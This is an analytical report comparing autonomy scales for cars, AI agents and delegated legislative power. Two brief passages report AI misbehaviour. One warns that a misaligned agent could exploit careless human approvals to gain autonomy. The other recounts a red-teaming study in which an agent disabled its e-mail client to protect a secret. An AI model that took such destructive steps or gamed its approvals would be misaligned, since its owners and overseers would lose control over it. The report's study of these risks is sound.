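The level 2 feature scores higher whenever *w* is more than 0.00375, or about 0.4 percent of the task. The shuttle scores higher only if steering and speed control count for almost nothing, as they would for someone who thinks a driver hands over no real authority while still supervising. That view is defensible, but the assessor has to argue for it, because it doesn't follow from the shuttle's higher SAE level. Weighting by distance driven instead of road length could also change the result if the shuttle runs all day and the car is usually parked.

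A higher level also does not necessarily require more advanced technology. People movers and airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything else out of their way. SAE International notes that a level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs considerably more capable technology than these systems do.

A feature's level only partly indicates how much control a user can take back. Features at levels 1 to 3 must disengage immediately when the user asks. At levels 4 and 5, the system may delay disengaging, for example until it has steered the car out of a convoy too tightly spaced for a human to drive in safely. Some vehicles at these levels have no driver controls, and a passenger may have only an emergency stop lever.

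### Confusion about the middle levels

SAE wrote J3016 for specialists, but car buyers, journalists and legislators use it too. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Delft University of Technology, examined how these groups use the levels. Seven experts from universities, research institutes, public authorities and the car industry met for three hours at a conference in 2023. They split into groups representing drivers, manufacturers and policymakers, worked out situations in which each would use a taxonomy, and then discussed what distinguishes the levels. One researcher sorted the notes into categories, which the research team merged into themes. The team also looked at media coverage, manufacturers' publicity and the owner's manuals of several level 2 systems.

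Earlier research that the team cites found that only the extremes, levels 0 and 5, are clear to consumers, and that the most serious ambiguity is between levels 1 and 3, which cover the technology on sale. Some level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel and may even initiate lane changes. To a driver, this can feel much like level 3, but a level 2 driver still has to watch the road, and the car's behavior doesn't make that apparent.

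In their own analysis, Kim and colleagues found that manufacturers implement the same level differently. Some add to the confusion by advertising hands-off systems as "L2+", which suggests they are nearly level 3. These systems are level 2, and SAE doesn't permit qualified levels. Kim and colleagues conclude that people read the levels as a ranking, even though SAE states that they are nominal. They recommend describing a system's capability and domain separately from the human's responsibilities. They also suggest replacing the numbers with a few named modes for the public, such as assisted driving and supervised automation.

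The study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. All seven participants were experts based in Europe, and they had to imagine the perspective of ordinary drivers because none took part. The study cautions that its findings may not generalise.

Some of the confusion they describe has more to do with brand names than with levels. They cite a survey in which 92 percent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before any level 3 car was on the European market. In the manuals they examined, manufacturers use names such as Autopilot and ProPilot Assist instead of the levels. Earlier research found that drivers feel less responsible when a system's name contains "auto" rather than "assist". SAE also discourages the words "autonomous" and "self-driving", because people use them inconsistently, sometimes for systems that do only part of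 the driving.

Experts can disagree about what a familiar feature name covers. Kim and colleagues give lane keeping assistance as an example of level 1, but SAE excludes it from the levels because it intervenes only momentarily. Kim and colleagues describe the feature as helping to keep the car centred in its lane, which SAE calls lane centring and places at level 1. An assessor who sorts features by name can therefore assign the wrong level even if they understand the sorting questions.

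### Level 3 and the driver who doesn't respond

Sheridan, the co-author of the ten-level scale, has also criticized level 3. According to Kim and colleagues, he questioned how well it accounts for the driver's actual authority and involvement. He was objecting to the 2016 edition of J3016, in which a level 3 system prompts the driver to take over and disengages after an appropriate time. If the driver misses the prompt or hesitates too long, nobody is controlling the car.

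The alternative is a system that disengages only once the driver has actually started driving, and otherwise tries to bring the car to a safe stop. Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over in time, *a* the benefit when this happens, *b* the benefit when the system handles the situation instead, and *c* the cost of a car that nobody controls. The expected values are

level 3 as defined in 2016: *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*

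the alternative: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

The alternative is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is positive whenever the driver might not respond. This assumes that drivers are equally likely to respond to either system. They might respond less often if they knew the car would look after itself, which would reduce the advantage. But *c* includes serious crashes, so their response rate would probably have to fall a lot to reverse the result.

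Sheridan also argued that the alternative fell between levels 3 and 4 of the 2016 edition and fit neither. The system performed the fallback if the driver didn't, which ruled out level 3, but the driver was still expected to respond, which ruled out level 4. The 2014 edition's level 4 did fit, because it described a system that alerted the driver but could reach a safe stop if the driver failed to act.

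SAE International narrowed the gap in the 2021 edition by explaining that a level 4 system may alert the person in the driver's seat, provided that it can always reach a minimal risk condition without help. Most versions of the alternative therefore seem to belong at level 4. A level 3 car may also have a "failure mitigation strategy" that stops it in its lane if the driver ignores the request. SAE treats this as a function of the vehicle rather than of the driving system, so it doesn't affect the level. Two cars can therefore both be level 3 even if one stops and the other drives on uncontrolled when the driver doesn't respond.

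### Levels as legal thresholds

Legislators have made the SAE levels part of the law, although SAE describes them as technical rather than legal. In Texas, a company that operates automated vehicles commercially must have an authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, this requirement became enforceable on May 28, 2026, and applies to vehicles whose driving system is capable of level 4 or 5. FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026) lists conditions that include a recording device and the ability to reach a minimal risk condition after a system failure. A level 4 feature is by definition designed to reach that condition, so the law turns part of the manufacturer's design intent into a legal requirement.

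California sets its threshold one level lower than Texas. The California DMV's deployment rules define an "autonomous vehicle", a term SAE advises against, as one that meets the definition of level 3, 4 or 5. A car whose most advanced feature is a level 3 traffic-jam system is therefore an autonomous vehicle in California but doesn't trigger the authorisation duty in Texas. The two states disagree about whether a human who must be ready to take over is enough of a safeguard, and each can state its position briefly by citing SAE levels.

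A threshold like this doesn't require equal steps between levels, or even agreement that the levels are ordinal, because the law can list the categories it covers. Companies can also know whether the law applies to a vehicle before they put it on the road. A continuous score would need a cut-off, and small decisions by the coder could then determine whether the law applied. For example, the office agent's delegation ratio was 0.4 or 0.57, depending on how the coder listed its payments, so that choice would determine whether it fell above or below a cut-off of 0.5.

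Texas and California may diverge further if SAE changes its definitions. Texas's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, defines each level by the April 2021 edition of J3016, while California's rules refer to that edition "as may be revised". A new edition that moved the line between levels 2 and 3 could therefore change which cars California regulates, even if the wording of its rules stayed the same.

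A legal threshold also gives manufacturers a reason to understate a feature's level. If the level depends on design intent, a company can avoid the duties attached to higher levels by declaring that its feature is level 2 and that the driver is supposed to watch the road, however rarely the driver needs to do anything. Draft testing rules from the California DMV (2026) would let the agency rely on any relevant information, including demonstrations of the technology and reports from other regulators, when deciding whether a feature meets the definition of level 3, 4 or 5.

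## Autonomy levels proposed for AI agents

Several groups of researchers have adapted driving levels to AI agents. Feng and colleagues assign an agent to one of five levels by its user's role while it works: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Like SAE, they treat the level as part of the design. Other frameworks have since reused their levels, including the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts the agents that organisations build for themselves into risk tiers and requires stricter governance at higher autonomy levels.

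### The user's role at each level

Feng and colleagues take one request through all five levels to show that an agent's autonomy can change while its abilities stay the same. Their example agent can operate a graphical interface, browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with the user. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

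At level 1, the user is the operator. The user breaks the question into subtasks, picks the sources and decides when to move from reading reports to analysing data. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report when the user clicks a button and offers code completions. It acts only when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion.

At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly, leaving the reading and summarising to the agent but keeping the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent can't get past a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can take over the agent's part at any time, for instance if the agent starts citing references that don't exist.

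At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks the user which areas of the literature to explore further and checks its references with them. The user can pause the agent and comment on its document, but may be unable to take over or edit the output freely. A user who wants to postpone the quantitative analysis has to tell the agent, which then rewrites the plan.

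At level 4, the user is an approver. Before the agent starts, the user can list the actions that need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent displays its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, whereas the level 4 agent chooses a casual, bullet-pointed format and asks the user to confirm it.

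At level 5, the user is an observer. The agent does everything from the plan to the finished report and works around obstacles by itself. The user can only read its activity log or press an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think these agents might be justified in closed environments such as simulations, or where the material is so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse.

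| Level | User's role | Who plans | How the user can change the work | When the agent waits for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User | Does it directly | Before every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edits it or takes over | When they hand work to each other |
| 3 | Consultant | Agent, with feedback | Asks for changes or pauses the agent | When it wants expertise or preferences |
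| 4 | Approver | Agent | Approves or rejects | When it is stuck or the action is consequential |
| 5 | Observer | Agent | Can only switch the agent off | Never |

The table has no column for the agent's powers because Feng and colleagues deliberately kept the tools the same at every level. An agent that writes economics reports and one that trades shares can both be at level 4.

Level 4 also covers a wide range of arrangements, since the user can choose what needs approval. One user might require approval only for logins, while another requires it for every click and so supervises the agent more closely than many level 3 users do. If the user specifies nothing, the agent has to judge which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues consider difficult to do reliably. They also worry that bored users will approve requests without reading them, and that a misaligned agent could exploit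 this to gain more autonomy.

### Certificates and autonomy cases

A company may misjudge its agent's level or have a reason to understate it, as car manufacturers do when a higher level brings legal duties. Feng and colleagues therefore propose that a third party check the level and issue an autonomy certificate, a digital document that gives the highest level at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of prompts and set of tools in a particular environment. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit evaluator such as METR, or a company.

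To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The autonomy case is modeled on safety cases, which argue that a system is safe in a given context. The issuer would run its own private evaluations, then issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or argument. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a different environment, the certificate could become invalid and the developer would have to renew it. A certificate is comparable to an SAE level that specifies its domain and has been checked by an outside party.

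Certificates could help developers who combine agents from different companies. A team of only level 1 agents would wait forever for someone to assign work. A team of level 5 agents might hardly communicate, and so would be hard to steer or audit.

Feng and colleagues also want safety assessments to measure more than whether an agent can complete a dangerous task by itself. In their example, a level 5 agent earns revenue on its own, while a level 4 agent fails to but would succeed if its user clicked "approve". An assessment based on unaided success would rate the level 4 agent as safer, although the risks are similar.

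### Testing an agent's level

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation", in which a user stands by to help and records what help they give. The user can be a person or another AI agent. Ordinary benchmarks measure how well an agent does alone.

The evaluator first sets a threshold *T* for success. The agent attempts the tasks alone, and if it reaches *T* on all the main ones, it is at level 5. Otherwise the user gives approvals and rejections, as at level 4. If this isn't enough, the user also gives the kind of feedback expected at level 3, and so on until the agent reaches *T*. The evaluator then uses the record of the user's involvement to assign a level. Classifying an agent as level 1 takes five rounds, so an evaluator can save money by starting at the level they expect.

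If *s*(*k*) is the agent's success rate when the user is as involved as at level *k*, the result is roughly

level = the largest *k* for which *s*(*k*) ≥ *T*.

Because *s*(*k*) depends on how good the agent is at the tasks, an agent's level can change even if it asks for approval at the same points. Suppose an agent asks for approval before each purchase, but goes ahead if nobody answers within a minute. It completes 75 percent of its tasks alone and 85 percent with a user's approvals, so a threshold of 80 percent puts it at level 4. The developer then replaces only the model, and the agent completes 85 percent alone, which puts it at level 5. Lowering the threshold to 70 percent would have put the old version at level 5 too.

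This conflicts with the aim of keeping autonomy separate from capability. The procedure correctly keeps a capable agent out of level 5 if it must consult its user before every action, because it can't finish anything without a user to answer. But a weaker agent that runs alone on simple jobs gets a lower level if the benchmark tasks are too difficult for it, even though nothing in its design makes it consult anyone. An agent with no means of receiving input, as at level 5, couldn't take part in the later rounds.

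The problem is serious for certificates, which are supposed to guarantee a maximum level. A low result shows that an agent needs help to succeed, but not that it will wait for help before it acts. An incompetent agent that acts without asking can do a lot of damage.

Feng and colleagues write that an evaluation should measure how much involvement an agent *requests*, but their procedure measures the minimum it *needs*. An evaluator could instead keep a user available throughout and count how often the agent waited for approval before a consequential action, whether or not it completed the task. That count would fit their definition of autonomy more closely. They present their own procedure as a sketch and report no trials of it.

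### What other schemes track

An earlier framework deliberately tied autonomy to capability. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed levels of performance, generality and autonomy for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, reproduces the five autonomy levels, in which the AI is first a tool, then a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally an "agent", meaning here a fully autonomous system. According to the survey, Morris and colleagues suggest that AI reaches higher levels of autonomy as its capabilities improve. Feng and colleagues disagree, arguing that better capabilities make agents more effective at every level.

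The role names are easy to confuse because Morris and colleagues name the AI's role, while Feng and colleagues name the user's. In the older Morris scheme, "consultant" is level 2 and means that a human consults the AI. In the newer Feng scheme, it is level 3 and means that the AI consults a human. "Collaborator" is level 3 in the Morris scheme and level 2 in the Feng scheme. A manager who hears that an agent works "at consultant level" can't tell whether the human or the AI is in charge without knowing which scheme is meant.

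Lassiter and Bent also describe four classes from the OECD. In the lowest class, the system only makes recommendations. In the second, it acts if a human approves; in the third, it acts unless a human stops it; and in the highest, it acts without human involvement. The first three correspond roughly to levels 4, 5 and 6 of the Sheridan–Verplank scale, and the highest to levels 7 to 10 combined, so the OECD classes don't distinguish systems by what they report afterwards.

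Each higher level in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) involves less user input and less developer-written code. Either can decrease without the other. For example, a developer can write every step of a program that then runs for years without user input.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE levels into a scale from A.0 to A.5, which mostly tracks how much of the work a system does independently. At A.1 the system does a single task independently, at A.2 it does a range of tasks, and at A.3 it does most tasks. At A.4 it does everything in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight.

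The level assigned to an agent depends on which tasks the assessor includes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, at A.3 because people have to start and end its games, handle technical problems and make sure it follows tournament rules. But AlphaGo chooses all its own moves, so an assessor who counted only playing Go could justify A.4 or A.5.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality as well as autonomy, and report all four ratings as a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a language model from 2024, has the same autonomy rating as AlphaGo, A.3. Its efficacy is E.3, while AlphaGo's is only E.1 because AlphaGo can affect only a game. A Waymo self-driving car is rated A.4 for autonomy and E.4 for efficacy.

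Efficacy is the closest of the four to a measure of powers, and it works like a small index. An agent that can only observe scores 0. For the others, the published scores follow a simple sum:

*E* = *i* + *e*,

where *i* is 1, 2 or 3 for limited, intermediate or comprehensive impact, and *e* is 0 for a simulated environment, 1 for one that the agent affects only through humans, and 2 for the physical world. Limited impact in the physical world therefore counts the same as comprehensive control of a simulation, since both score 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scores as heuristics and accept that the relative weights may need adjusting.

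*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) also starts from the driving levels, but focuses on how independently an AI teammate makes decisions. A grammar checker that only suggests corrections is at level 1, and a robot vacuum cleaner that needs help with new obstacles is at level 2. At level 3 the agent must also decide when to hand control back, like a surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls a surgeon if it bleeds unexpectedly. A warehouse robot that supervisors can override is at level 4, and a system that runs a farm's planting, irrigation and harvests without oversight is at level 5.

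The same change can raise an agent's level on Mirsky's scale and lower it on the user-role scale of Feng and colleagues, because Mirsky's level 3 requires an agent to recognise its own limits. Suppose a developer teaches an agent that never asks for help to call the user when a task is beyond it. The agent could rise from level 2 to level 3 on Mirsky's scale, but it would fall from level 5 to level 4 on the user-role scale because the user now has to deal with the problems it can't solve.

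Mirsky also wants agents to disobey in some situations. For example, the warehouse robot might break through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. If its owner has authorised this, an assessor who treats the fence as a firm limit will underestimate the robot's authority.

### One set of agents on four scales

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that are hard to assign to an autonomy level. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. The agents had e-mail accounts and unrestricted access to the command line of their own virtual machines, in some cases with administrator rights. They could also rewrite their own operating instructions.

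Shapira and colleagues, who include Mirsky, place the agents at Mirsky's level 2. The agents could send e-mail, run commands and manage files, but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. The other placements below are this report's own, based on comparing Shapira and colleagues' description of the agents with each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | What raises the level | Level of these agents | Reason |
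|---|---|---|---|
| Mirsky | More independent decisions and, from level 3, knowing when to hand over | 2 | They often didn't recognise their limits |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A larger share of the work done independently | A.2 or A.3 | They did a range of tasks, but humans often had to step in |
| Feng and colleagues | Less user involvement by design | 4 for e-mail | They answered routine messages and referred suspicious ones to their owners |
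| Morris and colleagues | The AI taking more of the lead | 2 | Humans initiated most of their actions |

The level 4 rating depends on judging the agents by their design rather than their behaviour. The software woke each agent every 30 minutes to check for work, so the agent could pursue a goal without its owner. In practice, the agents usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously, and scheduled tasks often failed to start. An assessor who judged them by behaviour might choose level 1 or 2.

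None of the four levels reflects the agents' unrestricted command-line access very well. If the owners had removed that access but left the e-mail accounts, the agents would have lost a lot of power but would probably have kept most of these levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's separate efficacy score would be the most likely to fall.

A low autonomy level can also make an agent seem safer than it is. One agent had no tool for deleting e-mail, so it tried to protect a secret by disabling its e-mail client. Its level was low partly because it lacked the judgement to refer such a problem to its owner, but its owner had still given it enough power to do the damage.

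### Separating permission from capability

Some frameworks from 2026 give an agent more than one level. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe one from the oil company ExxonMobil in *Separating Capability from Permission*. Reviewers assign an agent a capability level from C1 to C5 for what it can do, and an Allowed Autonomy Level from A1 to A5 for what it may do. They point out that companies already treat human employees this way, since someone who is fully able to do a job may still need approval.

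At A1 the agent carries out a limited task when a human calls it, and at A2 it gives advice. At A3 it acts under supervision. At A4 it pursues a goal within fixed constraints, without approval for individual steps, and at A5 it runs operations within policies that humans have set. The allowed level can't be higher than the capability level, which leaves 15 of the 25 combinations of the two. Within this limit, the reviewers choose a level based on the risk, whether the actions are reversible and who is accountable. An application that is too risky even at A1 has to be redesigned.

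ExxonMobil has deployed two systems that show how the levels differ. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Each of its component agents is at C3, but the whole system is at C4 because together the agents can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair from a single request. The system is allowed only A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other systems use.

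The other system helps engineers who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3 but is allowed only A2, so it may advise but not act. Its conclusions are hard to verify, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is installed in a well. A single level would not have shown that both systems could do more than ExxonMobil permits.

The cap doesn't suit simple machines. A camera that recognises faulty parts and removes them from an assembly line seems to be at C1, like the pattern-recognition models that Zheng and colleagues give as examples. The cap could then limit it to A1, where a human calls the agent each time, even though it can safely run all day.

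The permission levels still combine several variables. At A3, an action must have human approval, be reversible, or include some way to limit the harm. An agent that waits for approval before every action can therefore have the same level as one that acts freely but can undo its mistakes. On the Sheridan–Verplank scale, the first would be at level 5 and the second at level 7 or above. Zheng and colleagues also leave measuring how much reviewers' judgements vary to future work.

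Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep Feng and colleagues' five user roles and add five levels of agency, which describe what a system can reach and change. At agency level 1, a system works only with text it is given. At level 2 it has safe local tools, and at level 3 it can read outside sources. At level 4 it can make changes that are easy to reverse, such as creating a draft case note, and at level 5 it can make changes that are hard to reverse, such as payments. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's action space, which includes its tools and permissions, from its autonomy.

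Two levels can describe the calculator agent and its many-tool counterpart without ranking them. Safin and Balta's own examples are a "Supertool", which updates official records but only when a human triggers each step, and an "Autonomous Monitor", which scans new legislation and posts briefings by itself but can't change any official record. They consider both workable in heavily regulated settings. An agent that is high on both scales, such as one that files contracts without anyone signing off, faces the greatest obstacles. Humans have fewer chances to correct an autonomous agent, so its agency usually has to be limited to what it can do reliably.

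An autonomy level and an agency level together still describe an agent only roughly. Safin and Balta note that adding a compulsory checkpoint moves an agent towards autonomy level 4 at that step, so its autonomy level can vary within a single job. Agency level 5 covers both an agent that can make one kind of payment and an agent that can make payments, file documents and rewrite records.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a format for specifying what a trading agent may do, called the Trading Governance Profile (TGP v0.1). The format defines autonomy "independently from action permission" and makes it one of eleven parts of a grant of authority. The other parts include the permitted actions, the accounts and shares they apply to, financial limits, approval rules and an expiry time.

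TGP has five autonomy levels. At A0 an agent observes, at A1 it can propose actions, and at A2 it can carry them out with human approval. At A3 it acts autonomously within limits, and at A4 it can also delegate to other agents. In Shajari's example, an agent with a maximum autonomy of A3 may trade three companies' shares. It can place orders of up to $20,000 by itself, but larger orders need a human's approval, as at A2, and it can't place orders above $30,000. The label "A3" correctly gives the agent's maximum autonomy, but it doesn't show that some orders need approval.

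The agent's authority can also change while the agent stays the same. If the evidence that it trades safely no longer applies, perhaps because the market has become too volatile, the example policy reduces its autonomy to A1 and its maximum order to $1,000. A certificate issued when the agent was first deployed could therefore be out of date within hours.

Shajari compares two grants part by part, like the four-function profiles of Parasuraman and his co-authors. If grant *A* is no more permissive than grant *B* in any part, then

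{requests permitted under *A*} ⊆ {requests permitted under *B*}.

If an owner raises the agent's maximum order to $40,000 but restricts the agent to one company's shares, neither the old grant of authority nor the new one contains the other, so Shajari treats them as incomparable. Shajari has tested the prototype only with simulated trading, but this point about comparing grants doesn't depend on how well the software works.

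These designs use more than one scale because a single ladder can't represent how much authority an agent has. An assessor can rank agents by how independently they act, but needs separate information about what they are able and permitted to do. Adding scales makes the description more accurate, but some agents can no longer be ranked against each other. Zheng and colleagues, Safin and Balta, and Shajari don't provide a rule for combining their scales into one measure of authority. Labels also differ in meaning between schemes, since "A3" means supervised action at ExxonMobil but autonomous action within limits in TGP.

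### How much autonomy developers accept

A single ladder may still be adequate for one task at a time. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, July 2026) used one to study how much autonomy software developers would give AI. It analysed answers from 448 Microsoft developers about tasks ranging from fixing bugs to mentoring colleagues.

The researchers adapted their five levels from a scale by Endsley and Kiris. At level 1, AI has no role. At level 2, it makes suggestions. At level 3, it can do the work, but the developer must approve the result before it takes effect. At level 4, the AI decides and acts, but the developer can veto it. At level 5, it decides and acts with minimal human involvement. The researchers considered using separate levels for the four functions, but chose a single scale so they could compare very different tasks.

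The survey asked developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role and what they didn't want it to handle, but it didn't ask them to choose an autonomy level. The researchers divided the replies into 1,535 answers about particular tasks. Three language models then assigned each answer a level by fixed rules, based on phrases indicating, for example, a refusal, an approval or a veto. The final level was the one assigned by a majority of the models, and it represents the most autonomy the developer would accept.

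To check the results, two researchers independently classified the answers in a random sample of 67 response sets. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The study used a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the levels, so confusing levels 3 and 4 counts a sixteenth as much as confusing levels 1 and 5. If the answers were spread evenly over the five levels, the researchers could differ by one level on 24 percent of them and still reach 0.94. One-level disagreements matter for measuring authority because levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the AI needs permission.

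About 8 percent of the answers fell between two levels and received a boundary label such as "L2–L3". SAE doesn't allow such labels for driving features, but in a survey they only mean that the developer's answer was ambiguous. The main statistical model treated these answers as somewhere between the two levels, while the summary percentages include them in the lower one.

The median answer was level 3, and 74 percent of answers were at or below it. That share would be about 66 percent or more even if every boundary label belonged to the higher level. Level 4 was accepted in 10 percent of answers and level 5 in 16 percent. Developers gave AI the most freedom in testing, code review and security. The median was level 2 for design and planning, and also for work such as mentoring and communication.

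Different attitudes seemed to matter at different steps. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI go from suggesting to doing the work. They were less willing to go from compulsory approval to an optional veto when they identified more with the task, and more willing when the task was more demanding. This suggests that developers hand over a different kind of authority at each step, rather than more of the same kind. The evidence is fairly weak, because the effects are small and the confidence intervals for the two steps overlap.

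The results come from one company that is enthusiastic about AI, and the researchers excluded 412 respondents because their written answers had too little content. They also classified survey answers rather than agents, which matters more for the choice of a measure. The high agreement shows that two people can read a short statement about a task and usually choose the same level or one close to it. An agent is harder to classify, because an assessor has to examine many kinds of action and decide whether to judge it by its design or its behaviour.

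## How a statutory discretion index is calculated

A law can grant dozens of powers and attach different limits to each, so assigning it a single level of discretion is as hard as assigning a single autonomy level to an AI agent that performs many kinds of action. Epstein and O'Halloran answered the same short questions about each law's provisions and limits rather than judging its overall discretion directly. They then used a formula to turn the answers into a score from 0 to 1.

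### Why Epstein and O'Halloran wanted a number

Critics of delegation in the United States argue that Congress avoids accountability by leaving hard choices to unelected agencies. Some want the courts to revive the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving away its power to legislate. The argument had become topical because of the Line Item Veto Act, which let the president cancel individual spending items until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1998.

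Examples can't settle how much Congress delegates, because people can find ones that support their view whether they think it delegates a lot or a little. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) mention in *Delegating Powers* that Congress raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11 percent in 1973, which left the executive nothing to decide. By contrast, the Clean Air Act of 1970 required industries to use the "best available control technology" and let the Environmental Protection Agency decide what "best" meant.

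Epstein and O'Halloran compare Congress to a company deciding whether to make a part or buy it from a supplier. Congress weighs an agency's expertise against the risk of unwanted results, so they expected it to allow less discretion when the president belonged to the other party and more when the subject was complex. To test this, they needed a score that was comparable across subjects and decades.

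### Counting provisions and constraints

Epstein and O'Halloran started with the political scientist David Mayhew's list of 267 important enactments from 1947 to 1990. Mayhew had compiled it in two sweeps, first from newspapers' year-end reviews and then from later judgements by historians and other observers. Epstein and O'Halloran added important laws from 1991 and 1992. They removed treaties, constitutional amendments and laws without an adequate summary in *Congressional Quarterly*, which covers Congress. This left 257 laws.

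The *Congressional Quarterly* summaries supplied the lists of major provisions. For each provision, Epstein and O'Halloran recorded whether it gave the executive branch discretionary authority. The delegation ratio is

*r* = delegating provisions / all major provisions.

The laws had 45 major provisions on average, ranging from one to 674, and more than 11,500 in total. The summary of the Tax Reform Act of 1969, for example, listed 136 provisions, of which three delegated substantive authority, so the act's delegation ratio is about 0.02 (3 ÷ 136).

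The other half of the coding covered constraints. Epstein and O'Halloran identified 14 types by reading the research on congressional oversight and the laws in their sample, then checked whether each law's summary mentioned each type at least once.

| Type of constraint | What the coder looks for | Share of laws |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking requirements | The agency must make rules or decide cases in a set way, beyond the general law on administrative procedure | 79% |
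| Reporting requirements | The agency must report on its rulemaking | 55% |
| Time limits | The delegated authority expires after a fixed period | 50% |
| Spending limits | There is a maximum the agency can allocate to an activity | 50% |
| Exemptions | Some group, product or interest is exempt from part of the regulation for a time | 46% |
| Appointment power limits | The president's power to appoint officials has limits beyond the Senate's usual consent | 32% |
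| Consultation requirements | The agency must consult someone before it takes final action | 29% |
| Appeals procedures | People harmed by a decision can appeal through a procedure in the act | 26% |
| Compensations | Some group gets extra time to adjust, or a concession for its costs | 16% |
| Legislative veto | Congress can overturn an agency's regulation on its own | 13% |
| Legislative action required | The agency's decisions take effect only if Congress approves | 12% |
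| Public hearings | The act explicitly requires hearings | 12% |
| Executive action required | The agency's decisions take effect only if the president or another agency approves | 11% |
| Direct oversight | An outside body reviews the agency's activities, for example through an audit | 7% |

Some arrangements are hard to match to this list. In 1988 Congress created a commission to choose which military bases to close. The defence secretary had to accept or reject all of its recommendations together, which clearly counts as required executive action. Congress could then pass a resolution of disapproval, but the president could veto it. Since Congress couldn't stop the closures on its own, this may not count as a legislative veto. The commission could recommend a closure only if the savings would exceed the costs within six years, which protected the bases that would cost most to clean up.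 That rule doesn't clearly match any of the 14 types, because it limited the choice itself rather than the procedure.

### The formula

If *C* is the number of types of constraint in a law, its constraint score is

*c* = (*C* / 14) × *r*

and its discretion index is

*d* = *r* − *c* = *r* × (1 − *C* / 14).

Suppose a law has 40 provisions, 12 of which delegate authority, and five types of constraint. Then

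*r* = 12 / 40 = 0.30

*c* = (5 / 14) × 0.30 = 0.107

*d* = 0.30 − 0.107 = 0.193.

Multiplying by *r* prevents negative scores. Subtracting 5/14 directly from 0.30 would give −0.057, but an agency can't have negative discretion. Multiplying by *r* also makes constraints matter more in laws that delegate more. A sixth type of constraint would reduce this law's score by 0.021, compared with 0.071 for a law that delegates in every provision.

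The formula also determines how much delegation a constraint offsets. A law that delegates in 8 of its 40 provisions without constraints scores 0.20, as does a law that delegates in 16 of 40 but has seven types of constraint. Treating these laws as equal assumes that seven types of constraint halve an agency's discretion, whichever seven they are. Epstein and O'Halloran chose the formula because it avoids negative values, expresses delegation and constraint in the same units, and gives a continuous score between 0 and 1. These properties are useful, but they aren't evidence that seven types of constraint halve discretion.

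### Results for 257 laws

The average delegation ratio was 28.4 percent and the average discretion index was 18.3 percent. A typical law had between four and five of the 14 types of constraint. Laws that delegated more also tended to have more types of constraint. Epstein and O'Halloran's published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.33 between the two.

Twenty-five laws delegated nothing and scored zero. Fifteen of them changed taxes, Social Security or the minimum wage. The 25 include the law that made Martin Luther King Jr.'s birthday a public holiday, which had one provision, and the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981, which had 80. Their equal scores are reasonable because neither law gave the executive any choice, even though the tax act set far more policy.

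Only nine laws scored above 0.5. High scores were most common in defence, foreign policy, the environment and health. The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958, which created NASA, scored 0.51.

Epstein and O'Halloran conclude that Congress doesn't hand over large amounts of authority. The average of 18.3 percent is fairly weak support for this, because a share of provisions isn't necessarily a share of authority. The differences between laws are more informative, as long as their provisions are roughly equally important.

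As predicted, Congress allowed less discretion under divided government, when no single party controlled the presidency and both chambers. The difference was 4 percentage points after controlling for the complexity of the subject and for how far the committee's views were from those of its party, which is fairly large given an average score of 18. The result was statistically significant in every version of the model that included divided government. A finer measure gave a similar result. A 10-point lead in seats for the party opposing the president went with a score almost 2 points lower.

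This gives the index some support, since a meaningless number would be unlikely to vary with party control. It can't fully validate the index, though, because Epstein and O'Halloran used the index to test their theory. If the prediction had failed, either the theory or the measure could have been wrong.

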